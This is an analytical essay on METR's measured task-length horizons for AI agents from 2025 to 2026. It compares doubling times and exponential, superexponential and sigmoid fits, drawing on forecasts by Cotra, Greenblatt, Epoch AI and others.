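The table leaves out three models that set or shared a record between these releases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out on consecutive days in November 2025, both with horizons of just under four hours. GPT-5.2 followed in December with a horizon of about six and a half hours. Including them would greatly change the doubling times calculated from one record to the next. With Gemini 3 Pro in the table, the calculated doubling time would be 700 days from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro, then 14 days from Gemini 3 Pro to Opus 4.5, which came out six days later.

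The list of records also depends on which models METR tests. METR has limited capacity, skips some releases, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Doubling times from one record to the next

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, the horizon grew from 60 to 121 minutes in 51 days, a doubling time of about 50 days. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled 3.58 times in 346 days, or once every 97 days on average.

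For comparison, the last column of the next table applies AI 2027's 10% rule to a curve with the same start and end. With n = 3.58, t = 346 days and r = 0.1, the formula for shrinking doublings gives a first doubling of 110 days.

| Step | Days between releases | Doublings | Measured doubling time | Doubling time under the 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 1.01 | 50 days | 110 days |
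| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 0.82 | 137 days | 100 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 0.58 | 188 days | 93 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 1.17 | 62 days | 85 days |

Under the 10% rule, the doubling time would fall by less than a quarter over the year. The measured doubling times differ by a factor of almost four and don't move in one direction. Progress seems to be slowing when looking only at the first three steps, and speeding up sharply when looking only at the last two.

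The two candidate curves are never more than about 12% apart over this period. With a constant doubling time of 97 days, the horizon would have been 87 minutes at o3's release, 195 at GPT-5's and 426 at Opus 4.5's. Under the 10% rule, it would have been 82, 174 and 392 minutes. All six values are inside METR's intervals, so a year of data this noisy can't distinguish the curves.

METR's intervals somewhat overstate the noise in a comparison between two models, because all the models attempt the same tasks. But there is direct evidence that the doubling times for individual steps from one model to the next are unreliable. On the older task set, TH1, the first three steps had doubling times of 68, 204 and 102 days, and the slowest was from o3 to GPT-5. On the new set, the slowest was from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. The change in tasks moved the apparent slowdown by several months, even though METR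 kept 155 of its 170 old tasks and revised only 53 of those.

The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the same complaint, using older models as examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and was obviously more capable, yet their confidence intervals overlap substantially. According to the post, the trend is visible over several years but not over shorter periods.

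### August 2025: GPT-5 looks slow

METR measured GPT-5 on the old tasks in August 2025 and got a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 27 minutes longer than the previous record. Its 80% horizon was about 25 minutes, up from 20. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI forecasters write, one commenter called the 80% result strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential curve. The commenter read the AI Futures Project's graph as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, which would have required a nearly tenfold increase over GPT-5's within five months.

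In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research estimated that the doubling time had been about 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. That is roughly 50% faster than the historical rate, but at the start of the year he had thought much faster progress was possible. He had considered it plausible that developers would greatly scale up reinforcement learning and reach an eight-hour horizon by August.

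He also noticed that a single jump at o3, followed by growth close to the historical pace, could explain the faster rate. The old task set fits this explanation well, with a doubling time of 204 days from o3 to GPT-5. He expected doubling times of about 170 days over the next two years and cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

The new tasks later weakened the case for a slowdown after o3. In January 2026, METR raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model had not changed, and its estimate for o3 from 94 to 121. The doubling time between the two therefore fell from 204 to 137 days. Readers who inferred a slowdown in August had relied on an estimate for GPT-5 with an interval of roughly one to four and a half hours, which was too wide to show a change of pace.

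Greenblatt expected superexponential growth to matter a lot eventually, but not before AI systems could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. One reason was that a plain exponential still fit the data well after many doublings, and a superexponential is a more complicated explanation. He also disagreed with the skills argument about the task length at which growth would speed up. He thought that someone who can do a task lasting a few months has most of the skills needed for one lasting years, but that the skills for a day's or a week's work are not enough for a project of several months. He expected AI systems to acquire this kind of general ability at even longer task lengths than people do.

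He expected doubling times to average 170 days before the one-month mark. He put the chance of a strong bend, with an average half as long (85 days), at 10% to 15%, and estimated that Kokotajlo would put it at about 35%. Over the following six months, from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the average was 104 days, between the two. That can't settle their disagreement, because a drop to a new constant doubling time would shorten the average just as much as a continuing bend.

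### AI 2027's curve and the 80% horizons

The four-hour prediction that the commenter read off the graph was more than seven times too high. In December 2025, METR reported that Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* described as about the same as older models. The best result on the old tasks was 32 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

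Lifland had replied to the commenter in August. He agreed that AI was progressing more slowly than in AI 2027, and noted that his own median date had been later than the scenario's when the group published it. He apologized for the graph, which showed a simplified version of the forecast, and said it was reasonable to judge the group by it. But he argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the forecast's actual simulation. As evidence, he posted simulated trajectories that were superexponential and reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Fixing the bug in the research speed-up made them match earlier AI models much better and GPT-5 slightly worse. He thought the revised forecasting model from May 2025 would have fit GPT-5 a little worse still.

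This defense of the forecast is fair, but it is a weak test because the simulation drew the starting doubling time from a wide range. Its trajectories spread out so much that a single new model could hardly contradict them all.

The forecast's central values allow a sharper check. AI 2027 started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months. The table compares growth over nine months because Opus 4.5 came out exactly nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The calculated rows leave out any speed-up from AI doing research.

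| Source of the 80% horizon | At the start | Nine months later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's graph, as the commenter read it | 15 min | about 4 hours | 16-fold |
| Each doubling 10% shorter, starting at 4.5 months | 15 min | 65 min | 4.3-fold |
| Every doubling 4.5 months | 15 min | 60 min | 4-fold |
| Measured on TH1 | 15 min | 27 min | 1.8-fold |
| Measured on TH1.1 | 10 min | 42 min | 4.2-fold |

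The written forecast was much too fast on the old tasks and about right on the new ones. Neither result is strong evidence about whether growth was superexponential. After nine months, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives almost the same horizon as the 10% rule, so the forecast's early success or failure depended on its starting doubling time. The four-hour miss was therefore mostly evidence against the forecast's steepness, rather than against superexponential growth.

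Lifland named flattening success curves as a sign of superexponential growth. The 80% horizons help check for this, because flattening should widen the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. On TH1.1, the 50% horizon was about 5 times the 80% horizon for o3, 6.7 times for GPT-5, 7.6 times for Opus 4.5 and 10 times for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was 70 minutes. The slope β of the fitted curve therefore fell by about 30% from o3 to Opus 4.6. By early 2026, someone arguing for superexponential growth could have pointed to this as the predicted flattening.

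There are two reasons to doubt it. Failures on very short tasks also flatten the fitted curve, as they did for Opus 4.6. And when METR tested about ten ways of fitting the success curve, the one that gave every model the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that the differences in slope between models are largely noise. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons then narrowed again with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model that METR measured in the spring. Its 80% horizon was just over three hours, and its 50% horizon was probably at least sixteen.

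The gap widened because the 80% horizon grew more slowly than the 50% horizon over the same twelve months. The 80% horizon rose from about 10 to 70 minutes, doubling about every 123 days, while the 50% horizon doubled every 97 days. So even the average pace for the year depends on the success rate chosen, although the two horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2019 to 2025.

### November 2025 to March 2026: the reading reverses

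The view that growth was relatively slow lasted into the autumn of 2025. In November, METR estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and called this an on-trend improvement over GPT-5. Around that time, a METR researcher informally polled about a dozen colleagues on what the 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. A forum user objected that these forecasts seemed well above trend.

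Weeks later, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the old tasks. Some readers took the result as a sign of sharp acceleration. One forum writer tested this by taking the rate at which Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models had improved and asking when Opus models, improving at the same rate, would have reached Opus 4.5's scores:

- On the 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 arrived about 4.5 months early.
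- On the 80% horizon, it was about a month late.
- On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, it was about on time.
- On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks, it was about 1.3 months early.

The 50% horizon was the outlier. Anyone who relied on it alone would have inferred far more acceleration than the other measures showed.

The release of TH1.1 in January added to the impression that growth was speeding up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (a doubling every 110 days), compared with threefold a year before 2024. The post describes this as a faster exponential rather than a superexponential, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets.

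On January 14, when the record was about five hours, Cotra published her forecast for the end of 2026. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th was around 40.

METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, and the model's horizon after the March correction was about twelve hours. Cotra withdrew her forecast on March 5, ten months before it was due. The uncertainty interval was too wide for her to take the twelve hours literally, so she relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour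 tasks after ten more months of progress. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Steady exponential growth would be enough to produce that guess. Going from 12 to 100 hours takes 3.06 doublings, and the end of 2026 is about 329 days after the release of Opus 4.6, so the doubling time would be around 107 days. That is slightly slower than the previous year's 97-day average. Cotra's reversal supports a faster exponential than the old seven-month trend, but it doesn't require doubling times to keep shrinking.

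The size of the last jump also depends heavily on which tasks are counted. METR recalculated the horizons using only the tasks whose text and solutions are not public, about 85% of the set. Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from excluding the five machine-learning problems from RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

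Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at optimization problems, which make up most of RE-Bench. Its success there is probably real. But if its horizon were 7 hours 11 minutes and that of Opus 4.5 stayed the same, the doubling time between them would be about 170 days instead of 62, so a handful of problems determines whether this was the second-fastest step of the year or one of the slowest.

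Greenblatt changed his mind as well. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both significantly exceeded his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 had beaten them again. He did not consider the first surprise alone a large update, since some models will always be bigger jumps than others, but a second so soon afterwards was harder to dismiss. He lowered his estimate of the 2025 doubling time from the 135 days (about 4.4 months) he had calculated in August to roughly 3.5 months. This agrees with TH1.1, on which the record rose from 38 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2 a year later, doubling every 110 days.

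His August estimate and his later one cover overlapping periods but lead to quite different forecasts. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. That would take about 21 months at the 170 days per doubling he had expected in August, or 13 months at 3.5 months per doubling.

### Why long tasks might stop being harder

Opus 4.6 also led Cotra to question whether the horizon would still be meaningful for much longer tasks. Her argument suggests another way growth could be superexponential, besides long tasks requiring few new skills. A one-hour task, such as fixing a single failing test, is nearly impossible to divide among people because each action depends on all the earlier ones. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide, though the parts still affect one another. A month-long project often goes faster when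 people split it up, and companies nearly always break multi-year projects into smaller milestones.

If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size. Some AI systems would plan the work and others would carry out the pieces, coordinating through written records. The measured horizon could then go from weeks to years without a matching improvement in the underlying model.

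Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that no list of assignments fully captures, and dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that sense might take two months. She still expected it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. A colleague proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, since the time one person needs includes work that could be done in parallel.

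The horizons up to Opus 4.6 can't test this idea, because it concerns tasks that take a person weeks or more, and METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours. Cotra suspected that her colleagues would struggle to build software tasks long enough to measure AI agents through the end of 2026. They added longer tasks that November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the models as getting harder to measure.

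## Statistical comparisons of the candidate curves

A year of measurements can distinguish the candidate curves only if they diverge enough in that year. The table below compares three curves that start at one hour on February 24, 2025, the time horizon and release date of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first doubles every seven months, METR's original long-run estimate. The second doubles every four months, roughly the pace since 2024. The third is superexponential and follows AI 2027's 10% rule, with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

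| Curve | Early February 2026 | Late November 2026 | Late August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.1 hours | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 7.2 hours | 38 hours | 181 hours |
| Superexponential | 6.8 hours | 63 hours | 1,380 hours |

METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The seven-month curve is below that range. The four-month curve and the superexponential are both inside it and only 6% apart. The superexponential is the lower of the two but overtakes the four-month curve at the start of April 2026, so models released before then are almost no help in choosing between them.

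The case against the seven-month curve depends partly on starting it at exactly one hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval goes up to 1 hour 46 minutes, and a seven-month curve starting there would reach 5.4 hours by February 2026, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6. That curve would be right only if METR's tasks made the older model look too weak and the newer one too strong, which is unlikely because both attempted the same tasks.

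By late November 2026, the superexponential is 1.7 times as high as the four-month curve. METR's intervals usually extend by a factor of two or more in each direction, so a single measurement still can't distinguish the two curves. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.5 months would reach 64 hours on that date, almost exactly the superexponential's value. Some exponential always passes through the starting point and any one later point, so it takes at least three well-spaced measurements to show that growth is faster than exponential. By August 2027, the 3.5-month exponential reaches 380 hours and the superexponential 1,380, a gap that should be visible even in noisy data.

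### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Fitting curves to the whole series uses more information than comparing two models. The most thorough attempt is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which came out in April. It covers four measures of AI capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, extended back to March 2022 with a score for OpenAI's GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1;
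- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several sets of problems, adjusting for how hard each question is;
- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. For METR's measure, the curves describe the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means steady exponential growth.

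| Curve | What it means for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant doubling time throughout |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a new constant doubling time |
| One line with at most one kink | One change of doubling time, at a date the data determine |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Doubling times shrink, but very gradually |
| Quadratic | The growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
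| Power law | Doubling times shrink at a pace set by the exponent |
| Exponential | The growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | The horizon becomes infinite on a definite date |

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The first was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024.

The eight candidate curves do not include AI 2027's formula. Like Epoch AI's hyperbolic curve, that formula reaches infinity on a definite date. In the hyperbolic curve, the logarithm of the horizon grows like 1/(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the date of infinity, whereas in AI 2027's formula it grows like −ln(1 − t/T), which rises much more gently until the very end. Here T is the time until infinity. A poor result for the hyperbolic curve would therefore be little evidence against AI 2027's formula.

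With eight curves and only a dozen or two record models, the most flexible curve will usually pass closest to the points. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted models left out of the fit, using *expanding-window cross-validation*. For METR's horizons, it first fitted every curve to the models released up to January 2024, enough to give each curve at least four or five points. It then predicted the horizons of all later models and recorded the errors. It repeated this with one more model in the fit each time, until the end of the series.

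The score is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. In natural logarithms, a miss of 0.69 means the predicted horizon was wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI calculated the score for the next model only and for all models within three, six, nine and twelve months. It chose the six-month score in advance as its main measure, as a compromise between forecasting a useful distance ahead and having enough data to check the forecast.

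Epoch AI ran two further checks on whether the ranking depended on details. First, it prepared each data set in four ways, for example by using only record models, or by using the numbered main releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another version filled in a value for every day between records, because a burst of releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Second, it left out one model at a time, or one stretch of days, and ranked the curves again. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With fewer than twenty models in a series, one trial is more than 5% of the total, so leaving out a single model could put a rival curve among the best.

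On three of the four measures, including METR's horizon, progress since 2023 sped up relative to a single straight line. Two separate lines predicted best across those three. The line for reasoning models starts higher than the other and is two to three times as steep. On WeirdML V2, the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best and there was no sign of a speed-up.

These results are good evidence against one constant doubling time from 2023 to 2026. They also favor a faster exponential over the steepening curves, but much less strongly, because several steepening curves also did well on each individual measure. Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

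The test also has trouble telling a faster exponential from a superexponential because the two curves diverge too little in six months. An exponential with a four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in six months. AI 2027's curve, continued from where it stood in February 2026, multiplies it by 3.6. The two forecasts differ by less than 30%, which is smaller than the uncertainty in nearly every horizon METR has published.

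The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight. Nobody fitting curves in early 2024 would have known that a second line was coming, since the first reasoning model was still months away. Even if two lines describe the period well, extending the current line may not give a good forecast, because another new kind of model could start a third. It is also hard to tell whether the line for reasoning models itself bends upward, because a gentle bend looks straight over only about eighteen months of data.

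### Fits that agree about the past

METR's original study, with data through March 2025, found that an exponential curve fit the horizons since 2019 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic comparison was more informative, because few people had expected linear growth to take horizons from two seconds to one hour in six years. That comparison was evidence against growth much faster than exponential over the whole period, but it could not reveal much about a change of pace in 2024, because the study included few models released after that change.

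METR also rejected a logistic curve, on which growth eventually levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential. While horizons are a few minutes long, a curve that levels off at ten hours can be nearly identical to one that levels off at ten thousand hours, so small changes in the data would move the fitted ceiling by a large amount.

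A forum post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, made the same point about all the candidates, using TH1.1 results up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It uses a Bayesian model, which starts from a range of plausible values for each unknown (the prior) and narrows it using the data. Unlike METR's two-step method, the model estimates each task's difficulty, each agent's ability and the trend in ability together, so uncertainty in one carries over to the others.

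The author compared four trends in ability. A linear trend corresponds to steady exponential growth, a quadratic to superexponential growth, and a power law to either, depending on its exponent. The fourth curve levels off. All four predicted the data about equally well. On the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened, each of them got about 0.067. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon were quite different:

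| Trend | Horizon reaches one month (95% interval) | Horizon reaches 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
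| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic trends reach a one-month horizon ten months apart, and the intervals around those dates overlap. They reach a 125-year horizon more than two and a half years apart. The choice of curve therefore matters most to people who think an AI needs a very long horizon before it can replace programmers.

The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and estimated that date from the data. Fitting the model to all the data left the range of likely dates almost unchanged from the one assumed at the start, so the horizons up to December 2025 contained practically no information about when, or whether, the horizon becomes infinite. This is the most direct statistical evidence on AI 2027's formula. Anyone who names a date for infinity is relying on arguments about skills and task length rather than on these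 measurements.

Under the linear trend, the analysis estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, so a seven-month doubling time is clearly too slow for this period. The power law's exponent was above the value for steady exponential growth, which counts against growth that was already slowing. The intervals for both estimates are probably too narrow, because the analysis treated METR's human times as exact.

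When the author added METR's older results, a kink appeared around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and no single smooth curve fit it well. This agrees with Epoch AI's preference for two lines. In a reply, Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original study, guessed that a straight line and a slightly steepening power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019.

In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, Kwa pointed out that the AI Futures Project's forecast date for the first automated coder can fall anywhere between 2028 and 2050 depending on the doubling difficulty growth factor, on which there is little data.

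### Curves for a different definition of the horizon

An analyst can measure an agent by the task length at which it succeeds as often as people do, rather than the length at which it succeeds half the time. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so this definition requires a lower success rate on longer tasks.

The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* applies the second definition to METR's data and argues that this human-relative horizon has probably been growing hyperbolically. It supports the claim with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. The analysis suggests, with substantial uncertainty, that AI agents will match people on tasks of every length around 2026 or 2027.

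The same author concluded that there was not yet much support for superexponential growth in METR's own measure. In a later discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, they repeated that METR's series is probably exponential and said the main point had been to warn readers against treating it as a direct measure of progress towards human level.

An agent's human-relative horizon can be infinite while its METR horizon is still finite. If people complete 90% of one-hour tasks but 30% of thirty-hour tasks, an agent that completes 35% of the thirty-hour tasks is ahead of people at that length, though its 50% horizon is shorter than thirty hours. The human-relative horizon becomes infinite once the agent's success falls off more slowly with length than people's does. The argument for an infinite horizon applies best to this human-relative version.

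However, the hyperbolic fit depends on how often people fail at long tasks, and METR distrusts its own figures for this. It paid people to produce successful attempts, which gave them a reason to abandon hard tasks early and move on to others. If people's true success rates are higher than measured, the agents' human-relative horizon is shorter and the curve is less steep.

Nguyen and Fithian found another way the scale can affect the shape of the curve. They estimated each agent's ability directly, without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic axis, so the overall trend does not come from the conversion. But they saw no reason for the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, which is roughly linear up to thirty hours, to stay that way for longer tasks. If tasks of 50 and 500 hours were about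 equally hard for AI agents, an agent improving at its usual pace would pass through that range very quickly, and the chart would bend suddenly upward even though AI was improving at the same rate.

### The case that growth is levelling off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data did not support exponential growth even over the short term. They fitted a sigmoid, another name for the logistic curve, to the 15 record models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

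h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. METR had reported that the *inflection point* of such a curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, was far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that it fell on June 6, 2025, a date already in the past.

The two results differ mainly because the teams measured errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the newest models have the most influence on the fit. Predicting 8 minutes for a model with a horizon of 4 gives a squared error of 16, while predicting 178 minutes instead of 162 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a miss of only 10%, gives 256. Their sigmoid therefore mostly describes 2025, when the horizon in minutes was rising almost in a straight line.

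Ge and colleagues did not expect readers to accept a sigmoid just because it fits, so they proposed a mechanism. They split an AI model's capability into the quality of the base model and the quality of its reasoning, and multiplied the two:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each of the two components follows a sigmoid over time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The estimated inflection point was November 21, 2024 for the base component and June 6, 2026 for the reasoning component. On this account, scaling up data and model size drove the growth until 2024, reasoning then took over, and growth from reasoning will also level off.

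The accompanying proof shows how several such components can look like an exponential when multiplied together. Early on, two sigmoids with inflection points some distance apart both grow exponentially, and their product grows at the sum of their rates. Between the two inflection points, only one is still growing, so the product grows at half its former pace. After both, the product is flat, and exponential growth continues only if new technologies keep arriving. Ge and colleagues accepted that breakthroughs had been common over the previous decade, but saw no guarantee of more.

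They compared five fits by their mean squared error. Taking the square root gives a typical miss, in minutes:

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

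The table makes the sigmoid look far better than it is. It compares the curves on a quantity that the single sigmoid was fitted to minimize and METR's curve was not, and it scores each curve on the same AI models used to fit it. Ge and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They called exponential growth plausible, said they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts are, and asked that later models be used to judge which forecast was more accurate.

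Later models are evidence against both of the paper's curves. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On the paper's task set, the record was 94 minutes in April 2025 (o3) and 138 minutes in August (GPT-5), so the single sigmoid's ceiling must be between about three and four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the paper's data and had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks. METR published that estimate seven weeks before the paper's date. However, the estimate's confidence interval was wide enough that the true horizon could be below the ceiling.

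TH1.1 raised METR's estimates for o3 and GPT-5, so a fair test on the newer tasks must also raise the ceiling, to between four and seven hours. GPT-5.2, at about six and a half hours, was still below the top of that range. Opus 4.6, at twelve hours, was well above it, although its confidence interval and its shorter horizon on the unpublished tasks alone left some doubt. Claude Mythos Preview then reached 17.4 hours in April 2026 (Malo, Yu and Qiu, *The Customer Is the Builder*, 2026). METR considers values above sixteen hours unreliable on these tasks, but a seven-hour ceiling could hold only if this estimate were more than double the true value.

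The two-component model did no better. Its projection stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026. That trend gives a horizon of roughly three hours for February 2026, below the entire interval for Opus 4.6. The reasoning component can at most double the horizon after its inflection point in June 2026. The seven-month trend gives four and a half hours for June, so the ceiling is about nine hours, which Mythos Preview had already passed in April.

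This rules out the two fitted curves, with their particular ceilings and dates. The idea that progress comes in overlapping waves is harder to test, because a new wave can always explain why the horizon kept rising.

### Checking an earlier trend against later models

Malo, Yu and Qiu, who were studying whether coding agents will lead companies to build software instead of buying it, tested an exponential forecast of what agents could do. They fitted the exponential only to the record models of 2023 and 2024, extended it, and compared it with the eight record models that followed. All eight had longer 50% horizons than predicted, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times its predicted value.

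If the line were right and the models' errors were independent, the probability of all eight models landing above it would be 1 in 256. But the errors aren't independent, because a record model has to beat every earlier one. After a single large jump, the next few records will also be above the line until it catches up. The eight models are therefore better evidence of one early departure from the line than of eight separate ones.

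A factor of 3.6 is still large, equal to about 13 months of progress at a seven-month doubling time. A forecaster who trusted the trend in late 2024 would have been off by about a year by around late 2025.

The check is strong evidence against an unchanged exponential, but it can't distinguish between the alternatives. Suppose the horizon doubled every seven months until early 2025. If it then began doubling every four months, a year later it would be 2.4 times what the old trend predicts. If it instead followed AI 2027's superexponential, it would be 2.3 times what the old trend predicts. A single jump followed by a return to the old pace would also put every later model above the old trend, by a constant factor. The median ratio can't distinguish such a jump from faster growth, but a ratio that kept rising from one model to the next would point to faster growth.

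Malo and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 129 days for the whole period since 2023, with an interval from 102 to 154. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar result from METR's trend fitted to TH1.1, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161), compared with 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (interval 162 to 223). These last two intervals narrowly avoid overlapping. Because the longer period includes the shorter one, the difference between the years before and after 2023 is larger than the difference between these two estimates.

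Analysts who start the fit later get a still shorter doubling time. A forum post from early 2026 gave four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and three months for 2025 alone. Superexponential growth would produce this pattern. If growth had instead switched to a faster exponential, the estimate would stop falling once the fit included only models released after the switch. Only the drop from four months to three helps distinguish the two, and it depends on a handful of models from one year. As the doubling times between individual records showed, adding or removing one model can change such an estimate by more than a month.

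Malo and colleagues also extended both trends. If the pace since 2023 continues, an agent will reach a 50% horizon of one working week (40 hours) around December 2026 and one working month (167 hours) around September 2027. On the trend since 2019, those dates are November 2027 and November 2028. Malo and colleagues warned that some of the speed-up could come from changes in the tasks and in which models METR tests.

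### Reinforcement learning as a one-time speed-up

In both Epoch AI's two lines and the model with base and reasoning components, the pace changes when reasoning models arrive. If Kokotajlo is right that companies caused the speed-up by rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, it is temporary.

The argument starts from how little computing power reinforcement learning used at first. Suppose it took up 1% of a company's training compute, and total training compute grows fourfold a year. The company can increase reinforcement learning 40-fold in the first year and 40-fold again in the second, raising its share to 10% and then 100%. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total, fourfold a year. The progress that came from the extra growth then ends, even though the company still spends more every year. In practice the slowdown would begin earlier, because the company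 also needs compute to build the base model.

This predicts three straight segments on a logarithmic chart, with horizons doubling every seven months until 2024, every three to four months while reinforcement learning catches up, and, according to the same forum post's forecast, every seven months again by 2027. The gain from the fast period would remain even after growth slowed. In two years, horizons that double every 3.5 months go through 6.9 doublings instead of 3.4, which would leave them about ten times as long as on the old trend, or two years ahead of it.

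The next table shows what this implies, starting from the twelve-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A gradual slowdown would give a result between the first two rows.

| Growth after February 2026 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time returns to 7 months immediately | 35 hours | 115 hours |
| Doubling time stays at 4 months | 78 hours | 620 hours |
| AI 2027's superexponential continues | 154 hours | 20,700 hours (about ten working years) |

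The starting value is uncertain. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was about seven hours, as measured on the unpublished tasks alone, every number in the table would be 40% lower, and the "unchanged pace" and "slowdown" rows would be hard to tell apart at the end of 2026. By the end of 2027, the rows are far enough apart that the starting value no longer matters much.

Epoch AI's results give some support to this explanation. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up, and Epoch AI suggested that companies had not aimed recent training at problems that allow only a few attempts and no tools. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

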